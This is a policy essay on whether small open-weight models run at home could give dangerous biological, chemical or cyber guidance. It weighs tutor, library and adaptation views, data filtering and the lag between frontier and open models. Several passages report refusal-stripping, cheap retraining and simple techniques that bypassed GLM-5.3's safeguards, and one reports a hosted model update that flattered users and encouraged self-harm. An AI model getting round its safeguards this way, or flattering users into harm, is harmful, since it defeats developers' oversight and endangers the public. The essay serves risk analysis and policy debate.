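# Whether small AI models that run on home computers could give dangerous guidance from public textbook knowledge

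## Small models, home computers and public textbooks

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Anyone can download smaller models and run them on a gaming PC or a good laptop, with no connection to the company that made them. These models can write working software and answer university science questions, and they learned much of what they know from public text such as websites, papers, manuals and textbooks. Informed people disagree about whether such a model could give someone real help in causing serious harm, and biological and chemical weapons attract the most concern. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same words for different things.

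### How a model learns and runs

A model stores everything it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers that determine how the program turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to knobs and dials on a machine. During training, software gives the model a passage with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the parameters hold a great deal of grammar, chemistry, law and history. They don't store the training text page by page, although a model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in it. A shorter second round of training gets the model to follow instructions and refuse certain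 requests.

Running a trained model takes much less computing than training it. The computer uses the model's parameters to calculate each fragment of the answer, without changing them. Training a large model takes a data centre and a great deal of money, but the developer only has to do it once. After that, anyone with a copy of the parameters needs only a machine with enough memory to load them.

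The risk depends largely on who holds a copy of the model's weights. Most developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, though the developer may keep the training text and training software private. A small local model is an open-weight model of up to about 30 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop or one consumer graphics card.

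The phrase "public textbook knowledge" needs care because no leading small model learned from textbooks alone. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's technical description of a small model it released in August 2026, lists the training material as publicly available data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products. Some developers do rely heavily on textbook data, either real textbooks or machine-written text meant to be as clear and instructive. Still, if ordinary public teaching material is enough to make a model dangerous, protecting secret information will not prevent the danger, because the training text never contained any.

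### Why it fits on a home machine

One short sum decides whether a model fits:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers usually train and publish models at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 billion bytes, or 60 gigabytes (GB), of memory. That is too much for a top gaming card, which has 32 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 15 GB and fits.

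Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it. The rounding mostly doesn't ruin the model, even though four bits can distinguish only 16 values and sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536. Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks for a 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer, and 0.2% for a 19.7 GB version. These are the developer's own figures, and an average can hide a larger loss on a particular skill, but they explain why home users rarely bother with the full-size file. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* explains that the company simulates the rounding while training some of its models, so that the parameters settle at values that still work after rounding.

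Three models from 2026 show what this means in hardware.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Memory at about 4 bits | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Google, June 2026 | 12 billion | 6.7 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, August 2026 | 27 billion | 17 to 19 GB | PC with that much graphics and system memory combined |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, August 2026 | 29.6 billion | 16.8 or 19.7 GB | Graphics card with 24 or 32 GB |

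The Gemma memory figure comes from Google, and the laptop requirement comes from Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*. The Qwen requirement comes from *Qwen3.8-27B*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally. New models come out every few months. The latest, Inkling 2 Mini from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, came out on 20 November with 26 billion parameters and runs on a Mac with 32 GB, according to Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*. These models are also capable for their size. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that its 27-billion-parameter model scores 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

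Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The compressed release *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4* takes up 19.54 GB instead of the predicted 13.5 GB because its makers left the most sensitive components at full precision. The conversation also needs memory. For an older 27-billion-parameter Gemma model at 4 bits, the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 16.2 GB for the weights, plus 1.4 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) or 11.2 GB for one of 32,000. Newer designs need less memory for the conversation, and Meta puts the amount at a few gigabytes even for very long texts.

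Speed is not much of an obstacle either, because the smaller version of Muse Glimmer writes faster than people read, even on a laptop. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, the gaming card with 32 GB of memory, it produces about 75 tokens a second, or about 233 with a tiny companion model that drafts tokens ahead of it. On a MacBook with an M4 Max chip, it produces 24 tokens a second, or 38 with the companion.

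The limit of 30 billion parameters is a soft one. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes an experimental program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model, about a hundred times the size of a compressed Muse Glimmer, on 25 GB of ordinary memory. The program is slow, but someone willing to wait for an answer can use models too large to fit comfortably in memory. The memory calculation is therefore best read as a guide to which models are convenient to run at home.

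### What the developer gives up

When a model runs in its developer's data centre, every request passes through the developer's systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a report on misuse that it had found over the preceding nine months. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case, a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus to make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. To do that, the company needed to see the text and have a filter between the user and the model. It could also have closed the account.

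None of this is available when the model runs on somebody's laptop. There is no account, and the developer never sees the question. In their review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can leave them off. Users can also remove the refusals that training built into the model, and thousands of models altered this way are already in circulation.

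Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the older version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

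The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Many such safeguards are part of the hosting service, such as classifiers that screen requests and rules that staff enforce against accounts. A downloadable model of the same ability would lack them. Its refusals on the day of release are weak evidence of how people will be able to use it a month later, and the developer's main decision is whether to publish it at all, based on the tests it ran beforehand.

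NTIA, the US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, gives two reasons why open weights might add to the risk from weapons. They are available to people who could neither build an advanced model nor get past a hosted model's refusals, and they are easy to share, along with any modified versions. NTIA uses tentative words throughout, such as "could" and "possibly". This caution is justified, because wider access to a model adds to the danger only if the model can provide something dangerous.

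Running a model at home can hide what a would-be attacker is doing, but it also protects other users' privacy. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for document analysis and personal assistants, where people may not want their files to leave their own computers. Outside researchers also need a model's weights to study it properly. Any measure that keeps small local models from attackers by making them unavailable would also take them away from these users and researchers.

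### From a fact to a working answer

Dangerous guidance means answers accurate and specific enough to bring a person closer to causing serious harm. A general explanation of how a disease spreads, or why a class of chemicals is toxic, is not specific enough to do this. A detailed answer that is wrong may even set an attacker back.

The simplest kind of guidance is a single fact, which a reader can find through a textbook's index. A plan is more advanced, because it selects and orders many facts to suit one person's means, and a mistake at any step can spoil the whole. The most advanced kind is troubleshooting, where someone has tried and failed, describes what happened (perhaps leaving out the detail that matters), and wants to know why. Books are poor at this because they describe what worked, and much of the skill of recognising what went wrong is tacit knowledge, which people learn by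 doing and find hard to put into writing. An assistant that could supply this knowledge on demand would offer something a library does not.

Tests can measure these levels separately. Meta reports that Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on a multiple-choice test of biological facts associated with weapons, 80.2% on questions about laboratory protocols and 37.0% on VCT, a test of troubleshooting in virology. The troubleshooting questions are hard for specialists too, and the tests do not share a scale, so comparing models within each test is safer than comparing one model's scores across tests. Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, scored 2.6 points higher on the biological facts, 1.7 higher on protocols and 11 higher on troubleshooting. In biology, then, the small model nearly matched the larger one on textbook knowledge and lagged most on troubleshooting, which textbooks leave out. In chemistry, however,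 the larger model led by nine points even on facts.

### What stands between a person and a harm

Guidance matters only where lack of guidance is the obstacle, and serious harms differ a good deal in this respect.

For some harms, the main obstacle is knowledge. Computer intrusion is the clearest example, since the attacker's tools are software and a model that can write it can do much of the attacker's work. For others, the obstacle is skill. Growing and handling a dangerous organism takes laboratory practice, which a correct written procedure does not give its reader. For a nuclear weapon, the obstacle is materials, because the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades but governments guard the fissile material. The means for the crudest kinds of violence are everywhere and everyone understands them, so such attacks are rare because few people want to commit them. Information adds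 next to nothing there, although a chatbot might still influence whether someone wants to attack. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told the American broadcaster NPR, in an article that Michigan Public republished, that the way altered models egg users on is a greater worry than the facts they provide.

Most weapons involve several of these obstacles. NTIA describes non-experts who might "design, synthesize, produce, acquire, or use" them, and only the first of these is mainly a matter of information. A model that helps a great deal with design may bring a person no closer to doing harm if they still cannot produce the weapon, but it may remove the last obstacle if design was the only step they could not manage.

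Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other sources available to them. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, the internet and libraries already allow. A model may give novices large uplift over a search engine but add little marginal risk if an equally good model is already free to download.

So the question of whether a small model full of public textbook knowledge is dangerous contains at least four others:

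- Can the model know it? Fifteen gigabytes is a small space for the world's technical literature, and some subjects barely appear in the training text.
- Will the answer be right? Models make mistakes in the same fluent prose that they use for everything else, and a novice is badly placed to notice.
- Does it help? The answer has to leave a person better off than a library and a search engine would, at a step where information was what that person lacked.
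- Can anyone stop it? After release the developer cannot. What remains is the choice of what to train on and what to publish, and control over the things no download can supply, such as materials and equipment.

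## Three views of the danger

Most writers on this danger agree that small local models keep improving, that users can strip out a model's refusals, and that nobody can recall weights after release. They disagree about how much a capable, willing model would help someone who means harm, and about what to do. One position, which could be called the tutor view, is that a model run at home will act as a private expert for anyone, including people who want to kill. The library view is that a model trained on public text offers little that a determined reader couldn't already get. The adaptation view is that the abilities will spread whatever governments do, but developers can leave some knowledge out of their models, and everyone else can use the time before then to prepare.

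### A private tutor for anyone

Two works supply most of the tutor view, and they cover different halves of it. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, wrote about pandemic viruses and tested a model with 70 billion parameters, too large for most home machines. Prateek Puri's *Small models, big threats* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, covers models of under 30 billion parameters but deals mostly with fraud, disinformation, and faked voices and images. Put together, the case runs like this:

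1. Abilities that first appear in frontier models soon reach models small enough for a home computer.
2. A capable model works as an expert tutor. It gathers scattered public facts, explains them at the user's level and answers follow-up questions, so a person without training gets further than they would alone.
3. Anyone can remove a downloaded model's refusals for little money, and nobody sees what the user then asks.
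4. A few people want to kill on a large scale, and a pathogen can spread faster than medicine can respond.
5. Releasing the weights of a capable enough model will therefore help some of those people, and nobody can undo the release.

Few critics dispute that small models are gaining abilities that once required larger ones, or that users can remove a model's refusals. Puri finds that the model size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year. When Meta released its Llama 2 models in 2023, hobbyists published an "uncensored" version of the 7-billion-parameter model within two days. Gopal and colleagues used an altered version of the 70-billion-parameter model that cost about $200 to make, while the computing for the original cost roughly $5 million. Puri adds that when hosted services close accounts for misuse, they push bad actors towards offline models.

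The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Gopal and colleagues argue by analogy with honest work: if an all-round tutor makes well-meaning biologists more productive, it should make ill-meaning ones more productive too, and the danger grows with the tutor's expertise. They don't claim that a model contains secret information. They also say that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good. Their claim is about later models, so it is hard to prove or refute with an experiment on an existing one.

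The fourth premise explains why people who think an attack is unlikely still worry about it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year "in expectation", meaning on average across many possible futures, nearly all of which contain no such attack. The figure comes mostly from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a noticeably higher chance, deadlier pandemics, or both. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and nobody has a good count of them.

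According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The tutor view draws on two works, but neither shows a laptop-sized model tutoring a novice through dangerous biology. Gopal and colleagues describe a tutor that doesn't fit on a laptop. Puri describes models that do, but concedes that nobody has fully proven they are good enough even for the digital campaigns he simulates.

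### What a library already offers

The best-known statement of the library view came from 1a3orn, whom Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* describes as an anonymous technology and science blogger. For *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn followed the biological-risk citations in an influential policy paper on open models and found very little underneath them. The essay opens with two tests that any evidence should pass. Its "Principle of Substitution" asks whether the model provides something people can't easily get by other means, and its "Blocker Principle" asks whether lack of that information was a significant obstacle in the first place. With the work of scholars of tacit knowledge added, the argument is:

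1. A model adds to the danger only where it supplies information that people can't easily get elsewhere.
2. A model that learned from public text mostly repeats what search engines, textbooks, courses and ordinary chatbots already offer.
3. Extra information matters only if a lack of information was holding the attacker back.
4. For biological weapons, practical skill, materials and organisation hold attackers back far more, and written answers supply none of them.
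5. A small local model therefore adds little danger, too little to justify taking such models away from everyone else.

The fourth premise matters most here, because if it holds, even a flawless tutor would make little difference. 1a3orn compares this to building an atomic bomb, where the real obstacle is getting refined uranium.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the fullest defence of that premise. Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, points out that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology, including gene synthesis and gene editing, would remove the expertise barrier. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where a Russian institute designed two biological weapons and sent samples and full, detailed protocols to the factories that were to produce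 them. The factory staff were professionals with state funding, but they could not make either weapon work until the designers came in person. At one plant in Kazakhstan the job took five years, partly because the protocol had to be adapted to local equipment and conditions, and the final product differed from the original.

She also thinks that people who expect AI to supply tacit knowledge define it too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Some tacit knowledge is like that, but some belongs to one person, who may not know they have it and can pass it on only by working alongside others for a long time. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require. A chatbot could plausibly help with the kind that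 can be written down, but it is much harder to see how it could help with the rest. New tools also require new expertise, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's position.

The Soviet evidence may apply only partly to small groups. The Soviet factories were trying to produce reliable weapons in quantity, and a small group might settle for much less. Gopal and colleagues also cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skill to assemble an influenza virus, so the skill is uncommon but not confined to a few state laboratories. The history shows that written instructions often fail even trained people, but not how often they would fail the people described in the tutor view.

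There is also a problem with how 1a3orn weighs the obstacles. 1a3orn reasons that if other things make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. That works when difficulties add up, like hours on a job, but less well when an attacker must get past every obstacle to succeed. To use invented numbers, if one attempt in ten gets the planning right, and one in a thousand of those also gets through the physical work, then one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Perfect advice on planning would raise that tenfold, to one in 1,000, even though planning was much easier than the physical work.

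Defenders of the library view can reply that theory and laboratory skill aren't independent. People who can do the laboratory work usually learned the theory along the way, and people who lack the theory usually lack the skill too, so a better plan would only bring them sooner to laboratory work they can't do. If so, a model could make the difference only for the few people who have the skill but can't work out the plan. The tutor and library views seem to me to disagree mainly about how many such people there are, which is a question about people more than about models.

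The argument is also narrower than its tone suggests, because it concerns only weapons that someone has to physically make. The fourth premise fails for computer intrusion and online fraud, the harms Puri mainly writes about. A reader could accept everything Ouagrham-Gormley says about laboratories and still agree with Puri about scams.

### The right comparison

Both sides want to know a model's uplift, but they disagree about what to compare the model with. 1a3orn complains that the 2023 hackathon, in which Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to question two versions of a model, included nobody working from search alone. 1a3orn considers even search alone too low a bar, and the essay's ideal comparison is a person with search, textbooks, journal articles, video tutorials, an online biotechnology course and an ordinary chatbot that refuses dangerous requests but explains biology. 1a3orn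 asks whether an altered model would speed up weapons work much for someone who already had all of these, or whether its absence would be "a fifteen-minute bump along an otherwise smooth road".

The essay's most effective passage parodies Gopal and colleagues, who had defended their conclusion by saying that language models simplify information for non-experts and save them from reading many web pages. 1a3orn imagines a world that got search engines only in 2020 and rewrites their paragraph, replacing language models with "Google search" and the internet with printed journals. Every sentence still makes sense, yet hardly anyone would conclude that governments should ban search. If the argument applies to every tool that makes knowledge easier to use, its proponents need to explain how language models differ.

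One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* drew a comparison with programming. Someone who wants a web application can spend hours learning from public pages or ask a chatbot to make it, so the chatbot changes who can build one even though the information was already public. Another commenter, who favours open source, thought that insisting AI won't help with weapons was a losing argument, since AI helps with nearly everything. But this commenter added that the same is true of paper and electric light, and wanted evidence that AI helps weapon-makers *more* than it helps people in general. A third preferred to ask whether a given class of models helps attackers more than defenders. This last question seems the most useful because it can distinguish paper, which clearly doesn't favour attackers, from an always-available AI virology adviser, which might.

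The comparison has also changed since 2023. Much of the mockery in that year's debate concerned a model that invented references and got facts wrong. One commenter warned the sceptics not to rest their case mainly on the weakness of current models, which was good advice, given how well small models now do on graduate-level science questions. But the alternatives have improved too. An attacker can now put all the innocent parts of a question to a far stronger hosted model, so a small local model adds only privacy and answers to questions the hosted model would refuse. That is less than everything the small model knows, but it may be the part that matters.

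Developers often measure marginal risk against models that are already free to download. By that standard almost any release looks harmless, because the previous one was nearly as good, but ten such releases can add up to a large change that nobody assessed as a whole. Comparing models with a library avoids this problem, since libraries change slowly. Developers can still use the comparison with existing models to judge what a new release will change, but a government that wants to know the total effect of open models can use the comparison with a library.

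Part of the evidence may never become public. A commenter who works in biosecurity said that people in the field often withhold their most convincing examples because publishing them would be dangerous. The commenter admitted that this makes it hard to notice when someone has been convinced by an example they misread. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in reasoning, funding and evidence, and should pay trusted opponents to check the work. This demand is reasonable, and meeting it would also protect the field from its own mistakes.

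### Public is not the same as accessible

The best reply to the library view is that information can be public and still hard to use. Tax law is public, for example, but people still pay accountants. To use public knowledge, a person has to find the relevant sources among millions, select the few that are sound and apply to their case, and understand prose written for specialists. Any of these steps can stop someone. A library helps mainly with finding sources, while a tutor helps with every step and fits the answer to what the person already knows.

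1a3orn's essay quotes a paper on AI and biological misuse that gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One hypothesis is that the cult's lead scientist, a virologist with a doctorate, misunderstood an elementary point that any relevant textbook contained and that a chatbot readily explains. 1a3orn objects, fairly, that this is speculation, and that the same paper leaves open whether models teach such subjects better than search engines do.

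More people may also try a project if it seems easy. Gopal and colleagues write, "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." Someone may start on a project after an evening of hearing from a chatbot that it is possible, but drop the idea after an evening lost in journal articles. 1a3orn asks why a chatbot in particular should create this impression, when videos and hobby laboratories are just as encouraging. One possible answer is secrecy. A person who hires an expert or signs up for a course has to ask questions of somebody who may become suspicious. A model on a laptop won't report anyone, and unlike a textbook, which is just as private, it can answer questions.

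The sceptics' best response is that choosing the sound source from several takes judgement, and a novice who relies on a model for that judgement can't tell when the model is wrong. This is Ouagrham-Gormley's main objection to AI troubleshooting. She argues that people without prior skill in a field can't assess the advice, and that even correct advice still has to work at their own bench. Gopal and colleagues partly concede the point. In their trial, the altered model could guide a user quickly provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which is a lot to expect of a beginner. They expect better models to weaken the objection, and this has probably already happened for plain facts. It is less clear whether the same is true of practical advice, where the right answer depends on what went wrong in a particular room.

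So the simple form of the library argument fails, because printing a fact doesn't make everyone able to use it. The stronger form still holds, since even if tutoring saves an attacker a month of reading, that hardly matters in a project that takes years and usually fails for other reasons.

### Preparing for the spread

Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy, accepts nearly all of the tutor view and rejects its usual conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she sets out a common chain of reasoning in safety circles: AI is advancing, it could make catastrophic attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, and society can't yet reliably prevent them. All of that seems basically right to her. The final step, that only a strict policy of stopping the spread can manage the risk, seems to her probably wrong. Her reasons combine with those of O'Brien, Casper and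 colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained without certain texts:

1. Once any model reaches a given ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly, until it runs on home machines.
2. Keeping a fixed ability from everyone indefinitely would therefore require more and more intrusive control, and would work less and less well.
3. Dangerous scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so a developer can leave it out without spoiling the model for other uses.
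4. Between a frontier model's first showing an ability and home users' getting it there is a delay, long enough to be useful.
5. Developers should therefore leave the narrow knowledge out, and governments and industry should spend the delay building defences.

Toner argues that a government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but stopping novices from reaching a fixed level of skill is harder because that level gets cheaper to reach every month. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Inspectors at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy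 and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium, unlike a file of model weights, is a physical bottleneck.

The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model starts from a weakness in refusal training, which changes what a model will say but not what it knows. *The Open-Weight Problem* calls such training "behavioral, not epistemic". Data filtering removes texts on a dangerous subject before training, and aims to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge to recover if its refusals are bypassed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this works for some things and not for others. A model can learn to insult people from almost any text, because insults take no specialised facts. A particular piece of virology comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never saw them has little to rebuild it from. The researchers' filtered models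 withstood far more retraining than models with ordinary safeguards, though they say such models can still use a dangerous document if the user supplies one.

Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it to prepare, with stronger computer security, disease monitoring, and checks on sensitive materials. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adapting society, alongside limits on what models can do. Toner doesn't object to holding models back for a while, since that lengthens the buffer, but she does object to treating the delay as permanent.

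This view depends more on the premise about useful delay than on the one about filtering, because a single unfiltered release of equal ability would undo much of what careful developers achieved. Its proponents disagree about how long the delay is. *The Open-Weight Problem* puts open models roughly three months behind closed ones, O'Brien and colleagues say six to twelve months, and Toner writes that what once needed a world-class cluster can run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. These estimates don't all measure the same gap, but a government can reorganise very little in three months. Toner admits that if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, she doesn't like society's chances.

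### Objections to filtering and preparing

The tutor side doubts that safeguards will last. A safeguard on an open-weight model has to be built into the weights, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains, and further training can then wear it away. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker needs good training data as well as a computer. The fairly harmless research dataset they used, with its accompanying tests, had reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one might be harder to assemble. That would stop an amateur but not everyone, and one capable person could share the retrained model.

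Biology may also favour the attacker so heavily that a head start doesn't help defenders much. Defenders of computer systems can send out a fix overnight, but Gopal and colleagues point out that COVID-19 countermeasures took over a year to develop and distribute, while new variants of the virus spread around the world in weeks. Puri, whose own remedies include social resilience, suspects that using AI to design and deploy a biological weapon could be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population.

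Sceptics have a simpler complaint, that public texts removed from a model's training data are still in the library. If access to those texts was never the obstacle, filtering makes the model less useful in medicine and biology for very little safety. After criticism of their 2023 paper, Gopal and colleagues added a statement that extra training on virology papers had not noticeably improved their altered model. 1a3orn remarked that developers could then leave virology out and release the model openly, since users apparently couldn't put it back. The remark was a jibe, and the extra training was too brief and cheap to settle the matter, but O'Brien and colleagues set out to test roughly the same idea two years later.

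Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that it makes sense to prepare for worst cases at all, and cites biosecurity projects after the September 2001 attacks as examples of money spent on exaggerated threats. She would focus on expertise and the integration of a programme's many parts, which she regards as the real barriers. Export controls help because they force a covert programme to use mismatched equipment. Even the threat of an inspection can make such a programme stop work, move its equipment and destroy stocks.

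Toner argues that people who oppose controls show that restricting access would be draconian and wouldn't work, then treat the matter as closed, although neither point makes the models any less dangerous. This is a good reply to the objection that controls would fail, but it doesn't answer the objection that the models add little. People often raise both objections in the same argument.

### Where the views part

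Much of the dispute comes down to facts that someone could in principle find out.

| Question of fact | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| How soon does a frontier ability reach a home computer? | Whether there is time to prepare, and whether arguments about large models apply to small ones |
| Can a file of 15 or 20 GB hold specialised knowledge and get it right? | Whether a small model can be the expert tutor at all |
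| Does knowledge stay out of a filtered model when users retrain it or give it documents? | Whether developers can release strong open models that are weak in one subject |
| How far does written help take people without laboratory training? | Most of the quarrel between the tutor and library views |
| Do models help novices or experts more? | How many people become newly able to do harm |

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most, and notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources. If models chiefly help people who are already skilled, as Ouagrham-Gormley expects, the number of possible attackers barely grows, though a few of them become more dangerous. If models bring complete beginners most of the way to a biological weapon, the number could grow a lot.

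The views share some common ground on policy, which doesn't depend on who is right about tutoring. Puri wants safeguards around the materials an attack would need, Toner wants screening of key services and materials, and Ouagrham-Gormley wants stronger export controls. 1a3orn's uranium comparison supports a similar approach.

The hard disagreement is over what to do with the models while the facts remain uncertain. Gopal and colleagues would make developers who release weights liable for catastrophes above a set size and require them to insure against the risk, so releasing a harmless model would cost far less than releasing a dangerous one. 1a3orn puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and weighs the possible benefits of open models, such as faster cures for cancer, against the harm. Each side fears an irreversible mistake. One commenter wanted temporary rules while researchers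 ran better tests, because released weights can't be recalled. 1a3orn replied that temporary rules would worry open-source supporters much less if anyone could believe that regulators would ever loosen them.

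## How soon frontier ability reaches a home computer

Estimates of the delay between frontier and open models differ partly because some measure the time until anyone can download a model as good as a given frontier model, while others measure the time until such a model fits on a home computer. The second takes longer because many of the best open-weight models need a server. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 160 GB of memory, five times as much as the largest gaming card has. A company or a well-funded criminal group could buy machines to run it, but a gaming PC could not run it at a comfortable speed.

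### From the frontier to a download

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. For each major open-weight release, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag is shortest at launch and grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Other flagship releases ranged from 71 days behind at launch, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, now the best American open-weight model.

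Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how far back it had to look to find a frontier model that was not clearly better. It compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

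The estimated lag depends a good deal on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times to allow for uncertainty, and it counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The measured gap depends even more on the kind of test. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers tuned their models to them or let the questions slip into the training text. Part of the difference could also come from the testing, since people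 running private tests on open models often use outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the original.

Results from real work also suggest that public tests overstate what open models can do. In an experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to work on their own problem, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to when it could help them.

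In computer intrusion, open models have lagged the best closed models by about half a year. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds GLM-5.3 about level with the best closed models from six to seven months before October 2026. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 performed like a Claude model from February on short, narrow tasks, but like one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. This fits the pattern in the general tests, where open models fall further behind as the work gets closer to real use.

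The gap has since "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out. Even with a steady gap, the abilities anyone can download keep growing, because open models follow a frontier that moved a long way in 2026.

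### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into it. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

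Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. The model became available for anyone to download between four and five months after Anthropic's announcement.

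In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building exploits from start to finish. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of open models, but Epoch's cyber index also puts GLM-5.3 (160) close to Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. By October the best closed models had reached 171.

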